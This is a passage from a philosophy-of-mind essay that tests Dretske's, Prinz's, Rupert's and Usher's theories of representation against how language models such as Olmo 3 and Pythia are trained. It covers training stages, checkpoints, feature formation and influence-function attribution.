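Another response is to use "correlation" in its statistical sense. Fodor and Dretske sometimes use the word to mean a high conditional probability. But if R lowers the probability of X from 0.999 to 0.990, the conditional probability is still high, but the statistical correlation is negative. A theory that selects the candidate with the highest statistical correlation passes the disjunction test but fails the distality test.

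A theory based on averaged mutual information also selects the pattern rather than the dog. Roche and Sober's version first selects the set of alternatives, such as *dog* and *no dog*, that shares the most information with R. It then selects the member of that set whose probability R raises by the largest factor. In the example with 10,000 occasions, R shares 0.35 bits with the presence or absence of the pattern and 0.27 bits with the presence or absence of a dog.

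The response that Roche and Sober find promising is to measure differently how strongly R supports X. Most of the obvious alternatives fail, but T7 passes both tests if its measure becomes

P(X|R)² – P(X)².

The new measure equals the original difference, P(X|R) – P(X), multiplied by the sum of those two probabilities, so it favours common candidates. With the probabilities Roche and Sober use for T5, X scores 0.39 and the proximal cause 0.38. In the example with 10,000 occasions, where dogs and the pattern are equally common, the pattern scores 0.70 and dogs 0.57. The new measure seems to help only when many dogs go unseen, and that is no better a reason for R to be about dogs than T5 provided.

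Roche and Sober do not claim that this theory is right, and they ask why anyone should square the probabilities rather than cube them. They also show that the theory fails a stricter disjunction test, in which X and Y must each raise the probability of R, as dogs and foxes do. X-or-Y then always scores higher than X, because its score includes all of X's score plus a positive amount. They conclude that the research programme deserves more work, much as biologists do not abandon explanations by natural selection whenever one of them fails. This is reasonable, but the squared measure gives little reason to expect the programme to succeed.

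### Evidence for distal content

In a later paper, *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober separate the question of what makes a state about a dog rather than a retinal pattern from the question of what would be evidence that it is about a dog. They set the first question aside. One question they take up instead is why natural selection would produce animals with false beliefs at all.

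They compare two frogs that live among flies and airgun pellets. The safe frog has a single belief, *fly or pellet*, which is never false, and it eats whatever prompts the belief. The risky frog has separate beliefs about flies and pellets, eats only what it takes for a fly, and sometimes confuses the two. The risky frog does better exactly when

c × s₂ × (1 – e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁.

On the left side, c is the harm from eating a pellet, s₂ is the probability that a pellet is present, and e₂ is the probability of taking a pellet for a fly. On the right side, b is the benefit of eating a fly, s₁ is the probability that a fly is present, and e₁ is the probability of taking a fly for a pellet. So the left side is the harm the frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the benefit it loses by refusing flies. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, c is 80, b is 2, and pellets are present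 on five occasions out of eight and flies on one. Even if the risky frog mistakes half the pellets for flies and half the flies for pellets, it avoids 25 units of harm and loses 0.125 units of benefit.

This explains how selection could favour beliefs that are sometimes false, if we already know what the beliefs are about, but it does not explain why they are about flies. The risky frog gains by responding in two ways where the safe frog responds in one. It would gain just as much if its two states infallibly represented two retinal patterns.

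Roche and Sober choose between such descriptions using the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. A simple model on which an animal sometimes makes mistakes may predict new observations better than a complicated one on which it never does. A scientist could then have good evidence that a frog's state represents flies without knowing what makes this true. Likewise, a child's history with dogs could be excellent evidence that R is about dogs even if it is not what makes R about them.

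## Is training on a corpus a learning history of the right kind?

The learners in these theories encounter things through their senses. A child sees a dog or hears it bark, and a predator that avoids droneflies, which look like bees, has usually met some bees. A language model trained only on text also has a learning history, but it has never encountered a dog. Whether this history could determine the content of its representations depends on what happens during training.

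### How developers train a language model

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the training text and many *checkpoints*, versions of the network saved at different points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers made the models.

Training starts with splitting text into text tokens. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the network then turns each text token into a list of numbers and uses the text so far to estimate a probability for every possible next text token. The training procedure compares this estimate with the text token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to make that text token more probable in that context and the others less probable.

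Suppose the text so far is "The vet picked up the", the next text token is "dog", and the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.05. The error is the surprise of "dog", –log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. A small change to the weights might raise the probability to 0.051 and so reduce the error to 4.29 bits. Training adjusts the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model once every 8 million text tokens or so.

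The version of this model that reasons step by step before it answers, Olmo 3 Think, went through six stages:

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, computer code | 5.5 trillion text tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages, mathematics, code, questions with answers | 100 billion text tokens in each of two runs |
| Long-context extension | Long academic papers, mixed with midtraining text | 100 billion text tokens |
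| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests, with answers that other models wrote | About 2.25 million requests |
| Preference tuning | Pairs consisting of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks on which a program or another model scores the network's answers | About 105,000 tasks |

Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining text, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. In the first four stages, the network learns by predicting the next text token. The last three stages are called *post-training*.

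### What each theory needs from a history

The four theories do not all require the same things of a learner's past, so a difference between a network and a child may matter to one theory but not another.

| What a child's history includes | Theories that need it | Nearest equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with things of the kind | Dretske, Prinz, Rupert | Text about those things |
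| A correcting signal | Dretske | The next text token, and later a score |
| A period that ends | Dretske (1981) | The last change to the weights |
| One continuing learner | Dretske, Prinz, Rupert | A set of weights, which people can copy or merge |

Usher's theory requires only probabilities that connect things with representations. Prinz's and Rupert's theories require the learner to have actually encountered things, but not to have been corrected. So if a training corpus provides the wrong sort of correction, that is a problem only for Dretske's theory.

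Older neural networks resembled Dretske's pupil more closely. From the 1980s, researchers trained many of them on examples that people had classified. A network might receive pictures labelled "kangaroo" or "not a kangaroo", so the correcting signal depended on which animal was in the picture. Cash's master's thesis on networks of this period, *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, examines Dretske's learning period through the case of Diedre, who learns to recognise kangaroos from teachers who show her only kangaroos and walruses. Cash argues that Diedre makes no mistake if a wallaby later triggers her kangaroo representation, though most people would say she does. This is because her training distinguished only animals that hop on their back legs from animals that do not, so her representation means something like *animal that hops on its back legs*, which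 is true of the wallaby. Cash thinks the word "kangaroo" misleads us about what the representation means, and that "representation #7934" would have been a better name.

The same caution applies to a feature that researchers have labelled "dog". A corpus provides many more contrasts than Diedre's teachers did, since text about dogs differs from text about wolves, sofas and tax law. But these contrasts are between passages, so a feature that distinguishes the passages perfectly might still represent a kind of passage rather than dogs.

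According to Cash, Diedre's teachers are responsible for showing her a wide enough range of examples. Olmo 3's developers also choose what the learner encounters, but with different aims. They trained many small networks on different mixtures of text and favoured the mixtures that led to better predictions on a set of tests. They also repeated the web pages that an automatic classifier rated most highly, up to seven times each. How often a passage about dogs appears in training therefore depends partly on whether it resembles the writing that the classifier rates highly. This affects Rupert's success rates as the light affected John's. If the developers repeat careful descriptions of dogs and discard careless ones, text about dogs may trigger a feature more reliably, though nothing about dogs has changed.

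### A sharp end to learning

Fodor complained that no moment marks the end of a child's training, but a network's training can end at a definite moment. Once developers stop adjusting the weights and save them, later prompts don't change them, so every text the network processes clearly comes before or after that moment. For Olmo 3, researchers can also look up the training texts, while no psychologist has a comparable record of what a child saw before the age of five.

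But a sharp line makes it harder to answer Fodor's bullfinch objection, that whatever triggers R after training would also have triggered it earlier. Dretske might reply that a child had changed a little in between. The saved network, however, has exactly the weights it had when training stopped, so a passage that triggers a feature now would have triggered it then. Researchers can also test whether the passage would have triggered the feature earlier, by giving it to a checkpoint from halfway through training.

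Dretske could still say that the passage would not easily have appeared in the corpus. Cash quotes a similar defence by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that a correlation does not become unreliable just because it could have failed, since by that standard no physical device is reliable. This defence is good when the troublesome case is a remote possibility, but in a web corpus it often isn't. After removing duplicates, Olmo 3's developers had 9.67 billion web pages, and they used 3.15 billion of them in the pretraining mix. Slightly different filter settings would have admitted millions of other pages.

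It is also unclear which point in training marks the end of learning. The developers saved a base model after the first three stages, then trained separate copies to reason at length, to answer briefly, or to learn directly from scores. They released Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, continued the same run to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Ettinger and colleagues report that they stopped there because they lacked computing resources, although performance was still improving. Suppose that a passage about a fox triggers the dog feature at step 1,000. If learning ended at step 750, this activation is an error, but if learning ended at step 2,300, the activation is part of the training that gives the feature its content. The boundary is sharp, but limited computing resources determined where it fell, whereas Dretske needs it to fall where the feature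 has come to carry the right information.

He could answer that post-training changes how a network uses its features but not their content. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their final post-trained versions. For OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, it also examines checkpoints after each stage of post-training. According to its subtitle, post-training changes how language models "read out what they represent". If the representations mostly survive, then on the 1981 theory the learning period could end with the base model, and everything afterwards could count as use.

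Dretske's 1988 theory could not treat learning as finished before post-training, because it makes content depend on how learning connects a state to behaviour. Post-training changes the connections between what a network represents and what it writes, so it may recruit a feature for a new purpose, much as the stings connected Buster's state to fleeing. A result that puts the end of learning early on the 1981 theory would therefore put it late on the 1988 theory.

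A network can also learn something from a prompt. If a user writes "In this game, a *blicket* is a dog that can't swim" and gives a few examples, a capable model can then use "blicket" correctly, although none of its weights change. This can count as learning even though its effects disappear when the conversation ends, since children also learn words that they use for one afternoon and forget. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 text tokens at once, which leaves room for many examples and corrections. It is probably best to treat the prompt as a short learning period of its own for whatever temporary representation it produces. The features that the network already had would keep the content they acquired in training. Dretske would then have to accept that one network can have many learning periods, some lasting only a few seconds.

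### What corrects the network

When the girl calls a sparrow a "robin," her father's answer depends on the bird. In pretraining, by contrast, each change to the weights depends only on the existing weights, the text, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. Imagine two worlds with the same corpus, including the sentence "A dog slept on the step." In one world there was a dog on the step, and in the other the writer made it up. The weights change in the same way in both worlds, because the dog can affect them only through the text.

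For facts about text, the next token provides much better correction than a teacher does. A father may mistake a bullfinch for a robin, but the token that came next in the document is by definition the right answer to what came next. This correction also doesn't depend on a teacher's intentions.

Some of the exercises for Olmo 3 come even closer to Dretske's lessons. For the long-context stage, the developers had an earlier model, OLMo 2, write questions about long papers, such as how many times a certain word occurs in a section. The correct answer depends on the number of occurrences, just as the father's answer depends on the bird. If training produces a feature that tracks this number, Dretske could explain why the feature is about it. The example supports his theory, but it doesn't show how the network could represent anything outside its text.

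Preference tuning uses a different correcting signal. For each request, the developers took a preferred answer from a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 and a rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-weight version. Training makes the network more likely to write the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The developers had found that further imitation of the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, while contrasting them with much weaker answers improved it. So a preferred answer can be useful in this stage without being correct, as long as it is better than the rejected one. The correction depends on a difference between two texts, and a dog can again affect it only through text.

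In reinforcement learning, the network writes several answers to one task, and each gets a score. The training signal for an answer is its *advantage*:

advantage = score of the answer – average score of the answers to that task

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right and scores 1, and the other three score 0, the average score is 0.25. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all four are right, or all four wrong, each has an advantage of 0 and the network learns nothing from the problem.

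A mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches a reference answer. For programming tasks, a computer runs the network's program and checks the results. This is the part of Olmo 3's training that most resembles the furm's sting, because the score depends on what happens when something outside the network acts on its output. It could help explain how a feature comes to be about an error in a program. But some of the tests are fallible in the same way as the girl's father. For several of the sources, a model wrote both a solution and the tests for it. If the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, the developers kept the task and deleted the tests it had failed, which could include tests that had correctly detected a mistake in the solution.

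For conversation, another language model, which has no more access to dogs than Olmo 3 does, reads the answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about post-training. They argue that some language models do stand in the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires, particularly models that have learned from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones they prefer. This could supply what pretraining lacks. If a vet rejects an answer saying that dogs can safely eat grapes because she has treated dogs that ate them, her correction depends on the dogs as well as the text. But whether this applies to a given model depends on how it was trained. The preference tuning of Olmo 3 Think used the contrast between answers from two sizes of Qwen 3 instead of human judgements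 like the vet's. Even when the raters are human, a rater who merely prefers the more fluent answer links the model to dogs no better than predicting the next token does.

### False and invented text

A corpus also makes it hard to meet Dretske's 1981 requirement of a probability of 1. Suppose that a feature fires at 1,000 passages that describe a dog in a particular place at a particular time. Here is one way those passages might divide:

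| Source of the passage | Passages | Was the dog there? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 600 | Yes |
| Fiction | 300 | No |
| Mistake or lie | 60 | No |
| Invented by a language model | 40 | No |

When the feature fires, the probability that there was a dog is 0.6, so the feature does not carry the information that a dog was there, even while the network is learning. The girl's training had to be unrealistically perfect to meet Dretske's requirement, but we can at least imagine a month of training on robins in good daylight. A general corpus includes fiction from the start, so training on it does not meet the requirement.

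Dretske might treat the writer's honesty and knowledge as channel conditions, like the elasticity of the spring in a fuel gauge. We could then calculate the probability from accurate reports alone. But novels are too common to ignore as malfunctions. And "honest" describes what a writer believes and intends, so a theory that relied on it would break the ban on appealing to intentions.

A better reply is that the network may learn to tell the types of passage apart. Novels and news reports differ in style, so a more selective feature might fire only at passages that read like reports. This would raise the probability that there was a dog, perhaps to 0.95, but could not raise it to 1, because a good liar can write the same sentence as an honest witness and the network responds to identical text in the same way. The feature cannot guarantee that there was a dog as long as someone could easily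 have written each of the triggering passages without one.

A feature can easily give a probability of 1 to facts about text the network has already received. If a feature fires only when the last token is "dog", its firing makes it certain that the last token is "dog". The requirement is harder to meet for the *next* token, because the same opening can continue in several ways. Even "It was raining cats and" may continue with something other than "dogs". So on the 1981 theory, the network's best candidates for determinate content are facts about the text it has just received.

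Dretske's later theory allows imperfect indication, so fiction in the corpus does not immediately rule out that a feature represents dogs. The test is whether the feature's relation to dogs helps explain why learning recruited it. Replacing the furms with murms would have prevented Buster's learning, but replacing every accurate report in the corpus with an invented one in the same words would not change the network's training. Dretske can reply that people would not have written the same words in a world without dogs, but the explanation then has to connect dogs to the feature through the writers.

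Model-written text adds another step between dogs and the network. About 58% of the midtraining text comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, although people wrote some of the material those sources draw on. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. If one of those questions is about a dog's diet, a dog may have influenced a person, whose post influenced GPT-4o mini, whose question influenced Olmo 3. A multiple-choice question also normally includes several false answers alongside the true one. For the long-context stage, OLMo 2 rewrote parts of academic papers in forms such as a film scene, a dinner party and a list of true or false claims.

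Synthetic text can be as accurate as human writing. For one set of puzzles, the developers used programs to check the answers and kept only the correct ones. On questions that a program can check, text filtered this way may come closer to Dretske's requirement than web pages do, but a program can't check whether a dog was on the step.

### Whose history counts?

Anyone can download Olmo 3's weights and run a copy. The copy was never trained itself, but its weights came from the original's training. Swampman, by contrast, resembles John only by accident. It therefore seems reasonable to count the original's training as part of the copy's history, and to say that the versions for long reasoning and for short answers share a history up to the base model and have separate histories after it.

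This is enough for Dretske and Prinz, but Rupert's theory has a further difficulty, because he also counts encounters after learning. Suppose two copies of a model have identical weights, and one answers questions for a vet while the other works for a fox sanctuary. Over a million conversations, dogs may come to have the highest success rate at triggering a certain feature in one copy, and foxes in the other. (This assumes that animals can trigger a feature through text.) The feature would then refer to dogs in one copy and foxes in the other, although the copies are internally identical. The problem is less obvious in people, because encounters usually leave some trace in them. Rupert could count only the encounters that changed the weights, but his theory would then have a learning period after all.

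Averaging the weights of two trained networks creates a learner with two histories. The developers of the 32-billion-weight model ran midtraining twice from the same starting point, with different random settings, and averaged the two sets of weights. The merged network scored higher on mathematics than the network from either run, by 2.9 and 1.6 points, although the averaged weights themselves had never been trained on any text. At the end of the long-context stage, the developers also averaged three checkpoints from a single run, which combined versions of the same network from different points in its training.

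Most of a merged network's history is unproblematic because both runs started from the same pretrained network, but what it learned later raises a problem. Suppose a new feature formed in both runs, but a passage about alligators triggered it first in one run and a passage about crocodiles in the other. Prinz needs a single incipient cause, and the merged feature has two equally good candidates. He could allow it several, as he did for the shared concept of jade, but the feature might then refer to both animals merely because the developers averaged two runs. Rupert can add together the encounters from the two runs, counting their shared past once. Dretske can treat both runs as parts of one learning period, but then a passage about crocodiles in either run would be enough to make the feature's content disjunctive.

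In *distillation*, developers train one model to reproduce another model's outputs. Ettinger and colleagues think the Qwen 3 models do better than the smaller Olmo 3 Think on tests of knowledge mainly because the Qwen developers distilled them from a larger model. Olmo 3 Think also learned from other models' answers during supervised fine-tuning. A distilled model is more like a pupil than a copy, because it has its own weights and its features form through its own training. Its teacher's history therefore matters only through the teacher's answers.

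This can matter even when the pupil repeats an answer word for word. Before training the larger Olmo 3 model, the developers removed answers in which the model that wrote them identified itself. "I am Qwen" is true when Qwen writes it but would be false if Olmo 3 wrote it.

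## What causes a network feature when it first forms?

On Prinz's theory, a concept refers to a kind of thing only if a member of that kind caused the concept to form. Suppose a trained network has a feature that is active when the network processes text about dogs. For Prinz's condition to apply, the feature must have formed at a certain time and a certain input must have caused it to form. For some networks, researchers can look for that time and input in the saved checkpoints and the text the network was trained on between them.

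### Following a feature between checkpoints

Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, points out that a feature found at one checkpoint is not automatically matched to a feature at another. Any date given for when a feature first formed therefore depends on a rule for matching features across checkpoints.

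*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a *crosscoder*, which learns one shared list of features for many checkpoints and gives each feature a strength at every checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also uses crosscoders, but measures how much each feature contributes to choosing a grammatical continuation over an ungrammatical one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint and tracks each feature by its place in the list. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) trains separate autoencoders and matches features whose activity on the same 20,000 text tokens has a correlation of at least 0.5.

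All four studies used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 published checkpoints for each size.

| Study | Networks (number of weights) | Checkpoints | Main result on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia (160 million, 6.9 billion) | 32 | Most features begin to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly Pythia (410 million) | From 0 to 153 | Most features form gradually |
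| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia (160 million, 410 million) | 7 | The rate at which features appear falls about 40-fold in the first 1% of training |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo, BLOOM (1 billion each) | 4 each | Some features keep their role, while others gain or lose one |

Ge and colleagues found that some features already exist in the network's random initial weights, and these tend to fade during training. The rest appear later, mostly from about step 1,000, after the network has learned roughly how often words and pairs of words occur. Most of these later features last for over 60% of the checkpoints. In the larger network, features that respond to the preceding text token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated pattern mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

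To see whether features form suddenly, Xu and colleagues took the 25 examples that most strongly activated a feature at the end of training. They measured how similar the network's activity was across those examples at earlier checkpoints, compared with random examples. The similarity was high from the start for features that respond to one text token, such as "century", but usually began low and rose smoothly for features that respond to a broader topic. They also sorted 256 sampled features into three groups: those that kept responding to the same token, those that shifted to something else, and those that began as noise and settled on a pattern.

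Stecher and colleagues focused on features that lasted through most of training. By step 1,000, 37 of 51 such features were present in the smaller network and 29 of 49 in the larger one. A feature for text about dogs may well form later. Many of the lasting features respond to things like damaged characters, word endings, or openings such as "Although", and Ge and colleagues found that more complex features tend to peak later (a moderate correlation of 0.31, in a sample of 100).

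Bayazit and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the text token "man". They compared its effect on the grammar task after the network had read 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion text tokens. The three checkpoints accounted for 52%, 1% and 46% of the total effect. If a feature exists only while it affects what the network does, this one almost ceased to exist and then came back. Prinz would then have to say which of its two beginnings determines what it represents.

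### Sudden changes

The idea that parts of a network appear suddenly predates these studies. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) traces it to a 2022 report on *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw on earlier parts of the text, and an induction head is one that continues repetitions. If "Rex barked" has occurred once, an induction head makes "barked" more probable after the next "Rex". The report described a rapid growth of these heads as a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

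Newer work also finds sudden changes. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that heads that retrieve information from earlier text appeared abruptly across 45 checkpoints from a single OLMo 2 training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) attributes sudden gains in particular abilities to several heads learning complementary patterns, so a sudden gain doesn't necessarily mean that a single component has just formed.

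A change that looks sudden on a graph can also span a lot of training text. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the interval between steps 1,000 and 2,000 covers about 2.1 billion tokens. Stecher and colleagues used no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so a feature they found at step 1,000 could have formed at any point in the first 2.1 billion tokens.

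More closely spaced checkpoints would narrow the interval, but they would not settle when a feature counts as existing. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) examines heads that, by the end of training, attend to the marker at the start of a text. At step 1,000 in OLMo 1B, these heads hardly attended to the marker, and their score was one-fiftieth of the threshold for counting as such heads. Yet removing them already hurt the network's accuracy far more than removing comparable heads. In Pythia at step 512, the attention pattern was present but had no such function. A head's attention pattern and its function can therefore form at different times, and either can come first.

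The parts of a larger mechanism can also form at different times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a mechanism in OLMo 2 that copies a label the prompt has used before and withholds one when no label repeats. In the 1-billion-weight model, copying was present at the earliest of six checkpoints, after 21 billion text tokens. Withholding appeared between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens.

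### Finding the texts responsible

*Training-data attribution* is the attempt to measure how much each training text contributed to something a network does. As *DATE-LM* (2025) defines it, an attribution method gives every training text a score relative to a chosen set of reference texts. The most direct method is to remove one text, train the network again and see what changes. This would take a separate training run for every text in the corpus, so researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*:

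influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training text and q is the text or behaviour we want to explain. The term g(z) lists, for each weight, how the network's error on z would change if that weight changed slightly, and g(q) does the same for q. H describes how steeply the network's average error on the whole corpus rises as the weights move in different directions. In effect, dividing by H accounts for weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. The score is large when z affects the weights in a way that matters to q.

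Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted this method to single components. They replaced the error on q with a measure of how well an attention head does its job, and counted only that head's weights. To test the scores, they trained small Pythia networks, with 14 million to 160 million weights, on altered data. Cancelling the effect of the highest-scoring passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Cancelling or repeating randomly chosen passages made little difference.

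The most influential passages were highly repetitive ones, such as computer code, markup, database entries, and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". They were spread evenly over the stretch of training that Chen and colleagues examined, including the part where induction heads appeared quickly. Passages from earlier or later in training also worked as replacements for the influential ones from that part. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers cancelled the effect of a random 95% of the passages there. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation and are a "collective property" of the training text.

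These experiments give good evidence about induction heads but less about a dog feature, because Chen and colleagues offer only preliminary examples for features and did not check them by retraining. Without that check, the scores are harder to trust, because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, add that the formula ignores the order in which a network learns. They trained a very simple network on a list of animals and plants with their properties. Early on, while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example *dog* helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made it worse at sparrows. Retraining without *dog* showed the same reversal.

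*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions give high scores to the right texts. One network was trained on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with certain sentences removed, such as those containing reflexives like "himself". If only the first network learned the construction, the removed sentences were probably responsible, so influence functions should give them high scores. The networks were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion text tokens. On average, the high-scoring texts were relevant, but they did not always have the property that had been removed. The paper also summarises results from Ruis and colleagues, who found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

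Sindlinger and colleagues also warn that removing one text at a time can miss the effects of groups of texts. If a million passages about dogs helped form a feature, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each passage could therefore get a low score even if the passages were jointly responsible for the feature.

### Batches, random weights and drift

Even if a feature appeared in a single update, no single text would have caused it. The training procedure works out how each passage in a batch would change the weights, averages the results, and adjusts the weights once. Suppose 30 of the passages push a feature towards responding to text about dogs, 10 push it the other way, and the rest barely affect it. Each of the 30 contributes to the feature, and none does so before the others.

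Prinz also describes the incipient cause as whatever caused a concept's first *tokening*, so we might look for the text that first activated the feature. But the network processes a whole batch with the same weights, so again no passage comes first. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of the text tokens in their sample. At that rate, a new feature would be active on about 10,000 text tokens in the first batch after it formed. None of these could have caused it to form, because the network processed them afterward.

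Some features first appear without any text causing them. About a third of the lasting features that Stecher and colleagues studied were weakly active at step 0, before the network had learned anything. Each text token starts with its own random list of numbers, so a direction that picks out the text token "dog" can exist by chance. A random-number generator causes such a feature, so Prinz's condition gives the same result for it as for Swampman's R, which lightning formed. Prinz could reply that training replaces a weak, accidental feature with a new one, but he would need to say how much strengthening makes a feature new.

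Drift in a feature's direction makes that question harder. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions just after step 1,000 are nearly at right angles to their directions just before it. If a feature has to keep roughly the same direction to remain the same feature, most of the features that existed before step 1,000 were replaced at that point, but if it only has to keep responding to the same text, many of them survived. Responding to the same text seems the better standard, because Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues both found that what a feature responds to can settle well before its direction does.

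But identifying features by what they respond to creates a problem for Prinz's covariation condition, which requires that dogs would activate a dog feature in nearby worlds where the network has that feature. If a feature must respond to dogs to count as the same feature, it meets this condition by definition. A looser standard, such as a correlation of at least 0.5 between the feature's activity at successive checkpoints, leaves some room for change, but small changes can add up. If the correlation is 0.5 between the first and second checkpoints and 0.5 between the second and third, the correlation between the first and third can be as low as −0.5.

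Features can also branch. In the network that Lee and colleagues studied, the internal states first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Before the last split, the network treated dogs and cats alike. If the state for dogs is a continuation of the earlier one, its first cause could as easily have been a cat as a dog. If it is a new state, examples of cats still helped to form it, because the network had to learn to tell the two apart.

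### Counting the whole batch

Prinz might answer that the incipient cause is the whole batch that produced the feature. This accurately describes the last step in the feature's formation, since the batch, together with the existing weights and the settings, determines the update.

But a batch contains text about almost everything. If the name of some kind of animal occurs once in every 100,000 text tokens, a batch of 2.1 million will contain it about 21 times. Any such kind could then count as part of the cause. Every other feature that formed in the same update, including one for tax law, would have the same incipient cause as the dog feature. We would have to rely almost entirely on covariation to tell them apart. The condition could still exclude a liquid that no text in the batch mentions, but it would not exclude foxes. It would also give too much weight to a particular batch, since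 Chen and colleagues could replace influential passages with others from different parts of training and get a similar result.

Under this repair, the cause is a set of texts. A dog could be part of that cause only if causing someone to write a passage counted as being in the training batch.

### The property that the texts share

A more promising answer is that the cause is whatever the influential texts have in common, and the evidence on induction heads supports this. Chen and colleagues found that different induction heads in one network had largely the same influential passages. They also had a language model identify the patterns in those passages and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training of four networks raised the scores of their induction heads by 10% to 16%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, networks that start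 from different random numbers also acquire largely consistent representations at similar times. If so, the kind of text a network is trained on matters more than which example comes first.

This repair gives up most of what was distinctive about Prinz's theory. The shared property acts the whole time a head is forming, so the first text to have it is no more important than the thousandth. It may also be hard to find a property shared by the texts behind a dog feature, because influential texts do not always have the property a researcher is looking for, and passages about cats may have helped form it too. Prinz can't say that the texts are all *about* dogs without first explaining how text comes to be about anything, so he would have to use a property like containing "dog", "leash" and "barked" in certain patterns.

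Such a property belongs to texts. Many of the passages may also share the property that a dog led someone to write them, but Prinz's own test from 2000, that an X must cause a concept *in virtue of* being an X, counts against using that property. The words of each passage would have changed the weights in the same way whether or not a dog had prompted them, so the passage did not help to form the feature in virtue of coming from a dog. But the same test would exclude the dog in a child's case, because a cardboard cut-out that made the same pattern on her retina would have had the same effect. Prinz can't use the test to deny networks distal content unless he also denies it to children.

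### Waiting until the feature is stable

The remaining repair is to ignore everything that happens before a feature stabilizes. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed once it has a stable meaning that lasts until the end of training. Their "meaning" is an annotator's description of the text that activates the feature most strongly, so Prinz would have to use a stable pattern of activity instead. He could then discount the feature's accidental beginnings in the random weights, and continued drift in its direction would not be a problem.

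The date would still depend on where he set the threshold. Suppose the correlation between a feature's activity and its final pattern is 0.4 at step 1,000, 0.7 at step 5,000 and 0.95 at step 20,000. The feature formed before step 5,000 if the threshold is 0.5, but after step 5,000 if it is 0.9. The date would also depend on later events. Suppose a feature responds to text about dogs from step 5,000 to step 140,000 and then broadens to all pets by step 143,000. If the developers had stopped training at step 140,000, it would have formed as a dog feature at step 5,000, but because they continued, it never formed as a dog feature.

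Taking a feature across a threshold doesn't make a training batch a special cause of it either. If the influence accumulated steadily, as Chen and colleagues found for induction heads, that batch may have contributed no more than the one before it.

Prinz could avoid this by counting everything that contributed before the feature became stable. That is more plausible, but it replaces a first cause with a learning period, which brings his theory close to Dretske's. He would also need a way to add up contributions that change sign, as the effect of *dog* on *sparrow* did. If a group of passages strengthens a feature by 5 units before step 10,000 and weakens it by 3 units afterwards, its total contribution is 5 if the count stops at step 10,000 and 2 if it includes the later steps. Either total would measure the effects of texts rather than of dogs, because only texts changed the weights.

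## What the statistical theories say about network features

In Rupert's and Usher's theories, a feature's content depends on how often it fires and what it responds to. Researchers can record both by running a network on as many passages as they like, without knowing when the feature formed or which text formed it.

Suppose that researchers try 10,000 passages, of which 1,000 are about dogs, and that one feature gives these results:

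| Stimulus | Passages | Feature fires | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about dogs | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Any other passage | 9,000 | 90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

For Rupert's theory, the researchers would compare 0.90 with the forward probability for every other candidate. For Usher's, they would also compare 0.91 with the backward probability that every other feature gives to passages about dogs. ("About dogs" is shorthand here. To respect the ban on semantic terms, they would have to describe the passages by the words in them.)

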